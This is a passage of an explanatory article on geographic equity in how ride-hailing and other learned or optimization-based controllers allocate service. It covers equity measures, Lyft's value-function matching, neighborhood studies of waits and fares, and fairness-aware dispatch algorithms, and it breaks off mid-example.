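# Geographic equity in resource allocation by learned and optimization-based controllers

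## What a learned controller decides and how its effects across places are measured

Geographic equity in resource allocation is the question of how evenly, or how justifiably, a shared service or burden is distributed across places. Public officials have long faced this question when siting fire stations and drawing bus routes. Software now makes a growing share of these decisions. A program at a ride-hailing company decides every few seconds which driver goes to which rider. Other programs decide whose solar panels to turn down when a power line carries too much, how much water a dam releases, and which ambulance answers a call. Over a month, these decisions leave some neighborhoods with more service, or less of the burden, than others, even though none of the decisions is about neighborhoods as such.

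In engineering, a controller is software that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions for it. The system's nodes or zones are the places that receive the service or bear the burden. A node can be a house on a power line, a village, or a whole country on a river.

### How a controller works

A controller repeatedly observes the current situation (waiting riders, free drivers, traffic) and chooses an action. The system then moves to a new situation, partly because of the action and partly by chance. Each step also yields a number called the reward, which might be dollars earned, trips completed, or minutes of delay counted as a negative. The controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Designers want a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which can mean giving up some reward now.

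Mathematicians describe this loop as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current situation, or state, contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of control methods, write the process in one line. With a reward in place of their cost, it reads:

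$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dollar received ten steps from now counts for about 35 cents.

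These parts define the value function, which gives the total discounted reward expected from a given state onward. For a ride-hailing driver, the state is mostly a place and an hour, so the value function amounts to a map that assigns a value to every location at a given hour. Being downtown at six in the evening has a high value because paid trips usually follow, while being at the edge of town has a lower value. Other things equal, a controller using this map will favor trips that leave drivers in high-value places. It learns this preference from records of past trips, so engineers don't have to program it.

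Controllers differ in where their policy comes from. Engineers fit a learned controller's decision rule to data or through trial and error, usually with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions that brought more reward more likely. Training can use old records, a simulator or the live system. An optimization-based controller uses a model of the system that people wrote, such as equations for how voltage responds to solar output. At each step, it solves a mathematical program to find the actions with the best objective, the optimizer's counterpart of the reward. In model predictive control, which Reiter and colleagues compare with RL, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then solves again with new observations.

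According to Reiter and colleagues, optimization handles constraints routinely and can guarantee them insofar as the model is right, whereas constraints are hard to achieve in RL and a changed task means retraining. This matters for equity because a city that wants a minimum level of service in every zone can add a constraint to an optimization program and expect the next solution to respect it. With a learned policy, engineers would usually have to change the reward, retrain, and check the result. However, RL does not need a precise model of the system, which is an advantage when the system includes the behavior of several thousand drivers.

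Many working systems combine learning and optimization. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes one deployed by Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. A learned value function estimates drivers' future earnings, and a matching program uses the estimates to pair drivers with riders every few seconds. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual industrial system as having three stages. Learned models predict whether a driver will accept a trip and whether either side will cancel, a hand-made formula turns the predictions into a score for each possible pair, and a solver finds the best set of pairs. The paper's own system, which the Chinese company DiDi has put into production and tested in five cities abroad, replaces all three stages with a single trained network. The outcomes it uses to measure a good assignment include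 acceptance, cancellation, pickup time and revenue, but not how service is spread across the city.

### Why a total is not enough

A controller maximizes one number, nearly always a sum over trips, households or hours. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, a simulation study of driverless fleets on real city maps, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two fleet coordinators can have the same average delay even if one delays every trip a little and the other delays a small group badly. Minimizing total travel time does not favor either one.

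A zone's service rate is the share of its requests that end in a ride. In a hypothetical city with three zones, the rate is 0.9 in zone A, 0.8 in B and 0.4 in C, so the mean is 0.70. A second city with a rate of 0.70 in all three zones has the same mean, but a request in its zone C is much more likely to end in a ride.

Several standard measures reflect the difference. The minimum is 0.40, the rate in zone C; a controller that follows max-min fairness gives priority to raising this figure. The best-to-worst ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.4, or 2.25. The zones' rates differ from the mean by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the square root of the average squared difference gives a standard deviation of 0.22.

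The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, runs from 0, when all are equal, towards 1, when one has everything. It compares every zone with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the service rate of zone $i$, $n$ the number of zones and $\bar{x}$ the mean. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies the same formula to players who draw on a common resource. In the three-zone city the gaps are 0.1 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. They add up to 1.0, and to 2.0 because the double sum counts each pair twice. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 0.70 = 12.6, so $G$ is 0.16.

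These figures do not move together. The table compares the city as it stands with two worse versions of it.

| Measure | Rates 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | All rates halved | All zones at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best-to-worst ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Halving the service everywhere leaves the ratio and the Gini coefficient unchanged, because both are relative, and even improves the standard deviation. Reducing service in A and B to the level of C produces perfect equality without improving service anywhere. Operations researchers identified this problem long before learned controllers. *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems* (Ogryczak, 2000) demonstrates it for the siting of public facilities, where placing a clinic infinitely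 far away makes everyone almost equally distant from it. Ogryczak concludes that a planner should pair an inequality measure with the mean, and proves that for some absolute measures, within limits on the trade-off, the pairing never favors a worse distribution over a better one.

The minimum avoids this problem but has others. Mulligan (1991), in *EQUALITY MEASURES AND FACILITY LOCATION*, notes that worst-case criteria are sensitive to extreme values, so one remote user can determine the whole result. They also don't reflect changes between the extremes. If zone B fell from 0.8 to 0.5, neither the minimum nor the best-to-worst ratio would change.

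Zones also differ in demand. Suppose riders make 500 requests in A, 400 in B and 100 in C. Then 450, 320 and 40 of them end in a ride, for a total of 810 out of 1,000, so the mean weighted by requests is 0.81. Weighting raises the mean from 0.70, but 60 of the 100 requests in C still go unserved. Ogryczak gives the general rule that such weights change the mean but not the worst case. In his weighted form of the Gini coefficient, the gap between two zones counts in proportion to the demand in both, and the city's figure drops from 0.16 to 0.08. A company could therefore correctly publish a mean of 81 percent and a Gini coefficient of 0.08, while a critic correctly published 70 percent and 0.16 from the same log. The weighted figures describe the typical request, while the unweighted ones describe places. Hu and colleagues use an unweighted standard deviation across zones to describe places.

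Measured inequality also depends on whether one counts rides or refusals. The refusal rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their Gini coefficient is 0.37, more than double the figure for service, and the worst zone's refusal rate is six times the best zone's. Only the standard deviation is the same for both.

An equity measure can be used to train a controller as well as to evaluate it. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) is an RL study of redistribution among centers that each serve a region. Its reward is the service ratio of the worst-served center, minus the average deviation from the mean ratio (0.20 in the three-zone city), minus a penalty if total service drops below a threshold. The penalty is meant to stop the controller from reaching equality by serving every center badly.

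Designers can build equity into a controller by adding a fairness term to the reward or objective to penalize uneven outcomes. They can instead impose a fairness constraint, which is a limit on unevenness or a minimum level of service that the controller must satisfy regardless of the reward.

### Choices behind the figure

Someone has to decide what should be equal across places, and the research gives little guidance. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) survey the definitions of fairness in use and find that they are highly inconsistent, that some are mutually exclusive, and that the choice between them is often arbitrary.

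The most common competing standards of geographic equity are equal shares and shares in proportion to need. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, computes two Gini coefficients for the same simulated patrols, one for officers per neighborhood and one for the ratio of officers to crimes. Both can be zero only if every neighborhood has the same number of crimes. If a city has twenty officers and two neighborhoods, one with 100 crimes and the other with 25, assigning ten officers to each gives a coefficient of 0 for officers and 0.30 for the ratio. Assigning sixteen to the first neighborhood and four to the second reverses these values.

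Need is also hard to observe. A controller usually has data only on recorded need, such as reported crimes or requested rides. Residents who have given up on a ride app make no requests, so a zone full of them can still show a respectable service rate. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, a position paper on location in automated decisions, warn of such feedback loops, in which a system neglects a district because it has little data from there. They propose deliberately gathering new data from under-sampled areas.

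A guaranteed minimum is a different kind of goal. In *Advances and pitfalls in measuring transportation equity*, Karner, Pereira and Farber (2025) note that budgets and physical limits rule out equal access everywhere, so some locations will always do better. They distinguish accessibility inequality, in which some social groups systematically have less access than others, from accessibility poverty, in which people cannot meet their daily needs. Under a minimum of 0.5, zone C fails and the gap between A and B does not matter, while under a minimum of 0.35 the whole city passes. The result depends on the chosen minimum, which has to come from outside the data.

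Designers must also choose which good to equalize. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice for households rather than zones. It studies firms that pool home batteries, electric cars and thermostats and sell the combined flexibility to the power market. Such a firm could equalize the energy that households supply, the price it pays them, or the net benefit they keep, but the paper proves that enforcing all three at once drives the firm's profit to zero. In the model, equal prices never help the less flexible households. In a case study with data from a Norwegian field experiment, fully equalizing energy raised households' total benefit by 12 percent and cut the firm's profit by 0.7 percent. The corresponding figures were 29 and 2.3 percent for equal prices, and 50 and 6.5 percent for equal net benefit. Chen and colleagues call the choice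 of metric a policy decision, which seems right because it determines who gains.

The period over which equity is measured matters just as much. If two villages take turns receiving all the water every other day, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 when measured daily, the highest possible with two villages, but 0 when measured over a season. *CoRe-MARL* uses the stricter approach of computing its service gap at every time step, while one of the methods in Reuel and Ma's survey compares the average reward each participant has received since the start. Neither approach is right in general. Crops may do well enough on water every second day, but a person in cardiac arrest needs an ambulance immediately, even if service evens out over the year.

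Finally, the results depend on where the zone boundaries are drawn. Geographers have known this since 1934 and call it the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena and colleagues explain that it includes a scale effect, from using larger or smaller units, and a zonal effect, from drawing different borders at the same scale. The three-zone city shows both, even though the rides served stay the same. Merging C with B creates a zone that serves 360 of 500 requests, a rate of 0.72, so the best-to-worst ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.25. If C is merged with A instead, the merged zone serves 490 of 600, or 0.82, against 0.80 in B. The ratio is then 1.02, and the city looks almost perfectly even.

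Saxena and colleagues ask researchers to report how their figures vary under several plausible maps. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) describes a related remedy, which is to repeat the evaluation over many partitions and average the results. The paper also questions tying each person to a single fixed location. A person may live in one zone, work in another and call for a ride home from a third, so a zone with poor service may not be where the badly served people live.

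### Places and protected groups

All of these measures capture spatial disparities, which are differences in service or cost between zones. Demographic disparities are differences between groups of people, such as those that anti-discrimination law protects by race or national origin, and either kind of disparity can exist without the other.

Suppose members of a minority make 200 of the city's 1,000 requests, with 150 in zone A, 40 in B and 10 in C, and drivers treat everyone within a zone alike. Then 171 of the 200 get a ride, a rate of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for everybody else. The minority gets slightly better service overall, even though service differs widely between zones. Raising zone C's rate to 0.8 would nearly close the gap between zones, and the minority would get four of the forty extra rides. Conversely, if drivers cancel on minority riders at the same high rate in every zone,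 and the minority's share of requests is the same everywhere, every measure of spatial disparity can be zero.

The two often overlap because housing is segregated. American lenders once denied mortgages to whole neighborhoods by race (redlining), and zip codes in much of the country still correlate with race. Saxena and colleagues cite a Bloomberg investigation that found Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately excluded minority neighborhoods, and income alone could not explain the pattern. They object that earlier technical work was motivated by this overlap but never tested it. Its methods even out results between locations, but no experiment shows that the groups in question gained anything. They add that a decision based on location alone is not unlawful in the United States, so a purely spatial definition of fairness may have little force in court.

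Hu and colleagues, by contrast, count systematic differences in delay between otherwise comparable trips as inequities in the service even when no demographic data exist. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats evidence of one kind of inequity as evidence of the other. Service rates by zone are enough to support a claim about places, but a claim about race needs data on who was riding.

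Some differences between places are legitimate. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) contrast flood insurance, where a desert house and a house in a rainy area should not cost the same to insure, with a credit score that drops because the applicant lives in a poor neighborhood. The data cannot show which pattern is legitimate. Their protocol for auditing automated decisions therefore requires declaring, before anyone looks at the outcomes, who counts as comparable to whom and how much variation across space a fair system may show. The protocol builds on *B-Fair* (2026), a statistical framework that compares pairs of similar individuals, partly because methods that divide a population into blocks inherit the boundary problem.

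Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities in which they knew which systems were fair. An audit should wrongly flag about 5 percent of fair systems. One that ignored legitimate clustering flagged 15.9 percent. One that used a threshold set for another population flagged up to 21.0 percent, because a fair system's score depends on local geography. Setting the threshold separately for each population brought the rate to between 3.4 and 6.2 percent, but it also reduced the share of unfair systems caught from 27.4 to 22.4 percent.

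## Driver matching at Lyft and measured differences in ride-hailing service

Lyft matches drivers to riders with a learned controller whose reward counts drivers' earnings regardless of location and has no equity term. Azagirre and colleagues began building the system in early 2020, as the pandemic disrupted ride demand and driver supply, and Lyft launched it in all its markets in late 2021. Earlier learned dispatchers were trained on past records and then ran for about a week without updates, whereas Lyft's system updates its estimates while running.

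### How the system pairs drivers with riders

Every few seconds, the software collects all unmatched requests and available drivers into a batch and pairs them. This can make pickups shorter overall than immediately sending each rider the nearest driver. Suppose driver B is two minutes from rider 1, and driver A is three minutes away. Under the nearest-driver rule, B goes to rider 1. A moment later, rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A, and has to take A. The two pickups take twelve minutes in total, while sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 would have taken eight.

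Within a batch, each possible pair has a weight $w_{ij}$ that expresses how good it would be to match rider $i$ with driver $j$. The software then solves

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every } j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The constraints give each driver at most one rider and each rider at most one driver. Mathematicians call this maximum-weight matching, and standard methods solve it quickly enough for live use.

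Lyft sets its priorities mainly through the weights. If the weights rewarded only short pickups, the solver would minimize pickup time. In the 2021 system, the weights come from a learned value function that estimates drivers' earnings over the next few hours. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am and go on to earn $300 and $150, so the value of being available in Oakland at that hour is the average, $225.

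The software corrects these estimates after every match:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the driver's current place and time, $r$ is the money from the trip, $s'$ is where and when the trip ends, $d$ is how long it takes, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much one trip can change the estimate. Idle drivers earn nothing, so the value of a place falls slightly with each cycle they wait there. It rises when drivers are scarce, as it did in Miami over one New Year.

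Some places have too few trips for a reliable estimate, so Lyft builds each value from several map cells, time blocks and vehicle types, giving nearby cells more weight. A quiet district's value therefore partly reflects what drivers earn in surrounding districts.

In San Francisco, only the downtown area has high values at night. On a busy weekday morning, commuting spreads high values over a much larger part of the Bay Area. A zone's value therefore depends on the time of day, and a low-value zone is not necessarily a poor neighborhood.

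### How the destination affects a request

The weight of a match is its advantage, meaning the extra money the driver can expect from taking the trip, including the effect of ending up somewhere else:

$$\Delta(s,a) = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

The new symbol $p$ is the probability that the trip is canceled, in which case the driver does not move to the destination.

Suppose two riders at the same spot request $15 trips, and the future value of a driver there is $50. The first trip ends where that value is $60, and the second ends where it is $40. Without cancellations or discounting, the first trip scores 15 + (60 − 50) = 25 and the second scores 15 + (40 − 50) = 5. The second trip would have to pay $35 to match the first trip's score.

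If only one driver is free, the driver goes to the first rider, and the second rider waits for a later batch. The formula therefore implies that requests bound for low-value zones tend to lose contested drivers, but Lyft has not published how often this happens or to whom. The effect also depends on a shortage of drivers. With two free drivers at that spot, the best total is 25 + 5, and both riders get a car.

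For requests that start in a low-value zone, the formula favors local drivers. A driver in a zone where the future is worth $40 gains 15 + (60 − 40) = $35 from a $15 trip to the $60 zone, which is more than the driver at the $50 spot would gain. The drawback is that the local drivers then leave, and the system ranks other trips above those that would bring replacements.

The matching system partly corrects driver shortages. If drivers become scarce in a zone where people keep requesting rides, the remaining drivers find work quickly, which raises the zone's value and the scores of trips ending there. Because this correction depends on paid trips, it does little for zones where would-be riders have stopped requesting rides or where most trips are short and cheap.

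### What the experiment measured

Lyft tested the new matching system with a switchback experiment, which turns the system on and off for everyone in a region. Splitting users into two groups would not have worked because both groups would share the same drivers. If the new system distributed drivers better around a city, the control group would benefit too. The schedule was partly random, and a block of hours that used the new system one week used the old one the next. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the team needed blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each change.

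The test ran for a month in all of Lyft's regions, divided into one set of dense, busy regions and another of smaller, sparser ones. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1 percent. Azagirre and colleagues report better performance in both the dense and the sparse regions, and estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

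The paper reports results only for the whole platform, and these can improve while service in some neighborhoods gets worse. For example, a city might have 1,000 unmatched requests a week, 800 near the center and 200 at the edge. If a new system cut the number near the center to 650 but raised the number at the edge to 220, the total would fall by 13 percent. There is no evidence that this happened at Lyft, but the published results cannot rule it out. Counts of unmatched requests also omit people who open the app, see a long wait and never make a request.

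Other companies use similar methods and metrics. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a learned value function that the company uses as one signal in matching. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that a dispatcher DiDi deployed raised total driver income by over 1.3 percent in A/B tests. Researchers have also built dispatchers with an explicit fairness term.

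Lyft's matching has continued to change. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with Lyft staff, describes scores that depend on factors including predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and driver utilization. According to the paper, after the software chooses a pair, the driver gets an offer and has perhaps ten or twenty seconds to respond. If the driver refuses or doesn't respond in time, the rider goes back into the pool for a later cycle, so a rider can wait a minute through three ignored offers before any car sets out.

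Lyft is moving to a system that offers one ride to several drivers at once. In simulations based on Lyft's records, this shortened the time to a match and increased the number of completed matches. The change could help riders headed to places that drivers tend to avoid, since they would no longer have to wait through one refusal after another. Ekbatani and colleagues do not test this in their main comparison, which covers speed, match quality and volume. They also assume that drivers accept offers as readily as before.

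### Waits and coverage by neighborhood

Outside researchers have measured ride-hailing service across neighborhoods since the mid-2010s. The best-known early results are more favorable to poor areas than one might expect, but they predate Lyft's 2021 system, so they don't measure its effects.

In the summer of 2015, University of Washington researchers collected nearly a million estimated wait times for UberX, Uber's standard service, across the Seattle region. Langston (2016), in *Uber service faster in low income Seattle neighborhoods, initial study finds*, reports that average waits were shortest downtown and in other dense neighborhoods, at under four minutes, and were under ten minutes in most neighborhoods. After adjusting for population and job density, the researchers found that each additional $10,000 in a neighborhood's average income was associated with a 2.3 percent longer wait.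 At that rate, riders in a neighborhood with an average income $50,000 higher would wait about 12 percent longer, which adds 36 seconds to a five-minute wait. The share of minority residents had an average effect close to zero, though a higher share was associated with longer waits at some hours and shorter waits at others. The wait times were the app's predictions, so they do not reflect drivers who canceled.

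Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer* describes an analysis of all 6.3 million Lyft trips to, from and within Los Angeles County between September and November 2016. The trips reached census tracts that are home to 99.8 percent of the county's population. With controls for other neighborhood characteristics, there was no sign that Lyft served poor or minority neighborhoods less. Residents of low-income and majority-Black neighborhoods took more trips per person, and use was highest where few households owned a car. Residents of majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighborhoods took significantly fewer trips, possibly because fewer people there had a smartphone or a bank account.

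A tract counts as reached after only one completed trip in three months, and trip records leave out failed requests and waits. The same project therefore included a field test in late 2017. Eighteen students hailed more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two fixed locations. Ride-hailing cars took an average of 5.6 minutes to arrive, and taxis took 24.3. Black riders waited 64 seconds longer than white riders for a Lyft, 52 seconds longer for an Uber, and ten and a half minutes longer for a taxi. Uber and Lyft drivers canceled on Black riders more often, by 4 percentage points, but nearly everyone got another driver and completed the trip. Because the students all used the same two locations, the test measures how drivers treated people and provides little evidence about differences between places.

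The findings on location are less favorable in Chicago. In *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024) simulated ride-hailing in the city using real trip data from before and after the start of the pandemic. They built on an earlier experiment in which riders with Black-sounding names had up to twice as many cancellations. At least 3 percent of drivers must discriminate to produce such a gap, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination*. In the simulation, those cancellations barely affected average waits because the app quickly found another driver.

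Black riders still waited notably longer even when every simulated driver treated all riders alike. Many Black residents live on the South Side, which is far from the busy downtown and has fewer drivers nearby. Rapid rematching can make up for a driver's refusal but not for the distance to the next available car.

The Seattle and Chicago results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because adjusting for density removes much of the difference that the Chicago simulation found. The adjustment compares poor neighborhoods with equally dense rich ones, which is the right way to test whether a company treats poor areas worse than similar areas elsewhere. But riders in sparse neighborhoods still wait longer because of the low density, and in Chicago segregation has concentrated Black residents in areas with fewer drivers.

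### Fares by neighborhood

Prices can also vary across a city, and most of the public evidence comes from Chicago, which publishes trip records from ride-hailing companies. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2021) matched 100 million trips to census data on the neighborhoods where they began and ended. Fares were higher in neighborhoods with more non-white residents and more people below the poverty line, and demand could not explain the difference. The companies keep their pricing software secret, so the study could measure the difference in fares but not identify which input was responsible.

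Later work has qualified these findings without settling the question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model to imitate ride-hailing prices on 81 million trips and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost as ride-hailing trips. The estimated fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15 percent of the trips and clearly above it for under 1 percent. They found insufficient evidence that ride-hailing costs more than taxis. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because a service can be cheaper than taxis overall and still charge some neighborhoods more than others. The model's estimates are also rough, typically off by more than five dollars per trip.

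In *Taxing Ride-sharing*, Leccese (2024) studied how prices changed after Chicago taxed ride-hailing trips. The increases varied with where a trip started and ended, and were especially steep in Black areas. They were also related to the quality of alternatives such as public transit. A plausible explanation is that riders without a train nearby mostly have to pay a price increase that other riders can refuse.

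*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares what riders paid per hour of driving, including tips and fees, across regions of Chicago. In 2019, riders paid about $60 an hour for trips in the central region, 7 to 13 percent more than in the cheapest region, the Northwest Side. By 2023, they paid $95 to $98 in the central region, 30 to 40 percent more than the $70 to $73 on the Far Southwest Side.

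This does not necessarily contradict the finding of higher fares in poor neighborhoods, because the two findings cover different periods and measure different things. A low amount per hour of driving does not mean that a rider gets a low price for a given trip, because trips differ in length and speed. The hourly figures do show why drivers might prefer the center. Dang and colleagues also linked anonymous trips into plausible workdays. With an assumed 15-minute wait per trip, a simulated group concentrated on the city's far southeast and south grossed about $27 an hour in 2023, compared with $46 for a group that often served the airport. Both figures include the platform's cut, and neither group consists of identifiable drivers.

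The data do not show whether Lyft's new matching, introduced between the two dates, contributed to the wider gap. They combine several companies, of which Uber is the largest in Chicago, and the price per hour of driving depends on the fare formula, trip mix and traffic as well as on any effect of matching.

### Separating the algorithm from demand, drivers and distance

Waits can differ even when a learned value function plays no part. In *Understanding inequality in ride-hailing service* (2024, published in the 2026 volume of *Transportation*), Gao, Hao and colleagues divide the wait into matching time, before a driver is assigned, and pickup time, while the driver is on the way. In two weeks of orders from Shenzhen, China, matching time depended mainly on the trip's characteristics, while pickup time depended more on the neighborhood's buildings, streets and land use. Trips to or from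 airports and tourist attractions had shorter matching times but longer pickup times.

Separating matching time from pickup time helps to locate the cause of a difference in service. The software's weights and drivers' refusals directly affect matching time, while pickup time depends on roads and the positions of free cars. The separation is incomplete because those positions depend partly on where earlier matches sent the cars.

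*The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (2026) analyzes how even a simple matching rule can make coverage uneven. If free drivers are at kilometers 2, 5 and 6 of a long street, the next rider is more likely to appear in the three-kilometer gap than in the one-kilometer gap because it is longer. If the driver at kilometer 5 takes the trip, the gap grows to four kilometers and becomes even more likely to contain the next rider. Sending the driver at kilometer 2 instead widens the gap in the other direction. The paper proves that even an optimal policy would choose one of these two neighboring drivers. The harm can be greater when demand is uneven, particularly if the gaps that merge are long stretches with few requests.

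Drivers' choices also contribute to uneven service. In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of what riders pay each week, after external fees, and began to show them how each fare was divided. The policy reached Los Angeles three months before neighboring markets, and *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses data from 47 million rides to compare them. Drivers worked between 9 and 33 percent more hours, depending on the statistical model. They also raised the share of their trips that began in high-demand areas by 17 percent.

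Waits in the busiest areas fell by about 3 percent. Preliminary results show a slight rise in the Gini coefficient of driver supply across small hexagonal zones. The policy changed pay and information but not the matching rule, so geographic inequality can rise because better-informed drivers go where the work is. More supply also attracted more demand. After the change, riders in Los Angeles opened the app about 3 percent more often relative to the neighboring markets, with the largest increases where demand was already high. Demand is therefore partly a result of service, and treating it as a fixed cause of long or short waits understates the role of other factors.

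The matching software still affects service independently. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) describes a learned controller at DiDi that decides when to hold back a possible match in case a better one appears. It holds matches with long pickups 0.28 percentage points more often than the previous method and those with short pickups 0.21 points less often, while the overall share held barely changes. Riders in areas with few drivers have long pickups more often, so they probably experience more of these holds. The holds could help or hurt them, because a held request may get a closer driver a few seconds later.

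*On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026) shows a larger role for design in a simulation based on Chicago. Riders on the outskirts have trouble finding someone to share with before departure because few people nearby are requesting rides. If the platform can match riders only before they leave, it may do best by cutting the downtown price to attract more riders there and pair them with each other. If it can also add a second rider during a trip, a passenger from the outskirts can set off alone and pick up someone along the way. This improves matching for the outskirts without changing the streets or the underlying demand.

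The switchback experiment would provide the cleanest evidence on Lyft's value function. It turned the system on and off within the same cities, at comparable hours and with largely the same drivers, so a difference in a zone's unmatched requests between the two conditions would be an effect of the algorithm. Lyft could calculate this difference by sorting its existing records by pickup and destination zone. Estimates for quiet zones would be noisy, so those zones might need to be pooled. A one-month experiment would also miss slower changes, such as drivers moving their usual starting points or riders giving up on the app.

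## Ride-hailing dispatch with a geographic fairness term

Several research groups have built dispatchers that, unlike Lyft's, consider how evenly service is spread across a city. The groups tested these dispatchers by replaying real trip records in a simulator. Those records omit failed requests, so the simulated demand does too.

### Training the value function on a fairer objective

Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, studied pooled rides, in which one car can carry several riders at once. Once a minute, their dispatcher lists the sets of requests each car could serve together and scores each set. The score is the immediate gain plus 0.9 times the learned value of the resulting situation. A solver then picks the best combination for the whole fleet.

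They started from an existing dispatcher, NeurADP, in which the gain is the number of requests served. To bring in geography, they replaced that number with the change in

$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{h_j}{k_j}\right) + \sum_i \pi_i$$

where $k_j$ is the number of requests that start in neighborhood $j$, $h_j$ is how many of them get a ride, and $\pi_i$ is the income of driver $i$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the variance of the service rates matters. The income term keeps the controller from equalizing the rates by serving nobody.

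Raman and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 100 million to 10 billion, because a single ride barely changes a neighborhood's service rate. Suppose a neighborhood has had 20,000 requests, and its rate is 0.1 below the average of ten neighborhoods. One more ride raises the rate by 0.00005 and lowers the variance by about one millionth. With $\lambda$ at 100 million, that adds 100 points to the ride's score, compared with 15 for the fare of a ten-minute trip. After 200,000 requests, the same ride would add only 10 points for the same gap, so the fairness term has less influence on dispatch as requests accumulate.

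A bigger practical problem is that the value function predicts future changes in this objective, which includes $\lambda$. A company wanting to put more weight on fairness would have to train a new value function before seeing the effect.

The test used New York taxi trips from one day in April 2016, with the city divided into ten neighborhoods and fleets of 10 to 200 cars. Surprisingly, with 50 cars, the objective that worked best for the worst-off neighborhood ignored neighborhoods and instead penalized uneven incomes among drivers. It also served the most riders overall. With 200 cars, plain NeurADP did best on both measures.

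Raman and colleagues think that evening out drivers' incomes steered them towards short, cheap trips, which left time for more trips. With 200 cars there were no longer enough short trips for this to work. These fleets were tiny compared with the demand, so most requests went unserved under every objective. Anything that increased the total number of rides therefore tended to help the worst-off neighborhood too. The result is weak evidence about a city with an adequate fleet, where serving one neighborhood better need not depend on completing more trips overall.

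### Adding the fairness term when cars are matched

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, avoided retraining by keeping the learned values fixed and changing only the scores given to the solver. They also computed a separate service rate for every pair of origin and destination neighborhoods, whereas Raman and colleagues counted requests only by origin. When requests are counted by origin, a refused trip from downtown to the edge of the city lowers downtown's rate, even if the rider lives at the edge.

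In their method, Simple Incentives, the score for giving car $i$ the set of requests $a$ becomes

$$s_\beta(i,a) = s(i,a) + \beta \sum_{r \in a} \left(\bar{z} - z_r\right)$$

Here $s(i,a)$ is the original score, $z_r$ is the past service rate of request $r$'s pair, and $\bar{z}$ is the average rate over all pairs. A request from a pair with below-average service gains points in proportion to the gap, and one from a pair with above-average service loses points.

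The formula is based on how much each ride would reduce the variance. A small increase in a below-average rate reduces the variance in proportion to the rate's gap from the average. For simplicity, the formula treats the average as fixed during an assignment and every ride as changing its pair's rate by the same small amount. The second approximation is inaccurate, because a ride changes the rate of a pair with 50 past requests more than that of a pair with 5,000, but it keeps the incentive from fading as records accumulate.

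Suppose one free car can reach two riders. The first rider's trip belongs to a pair with a service rate of 0.9, and the second's to a pair with a rate of 0.4. The average rate is 0.7. Each ride earns 1 point immediately. The learned value of what follows is 3.0 after the first trip and 2.8 after the second, while staying free is worth 3.5.

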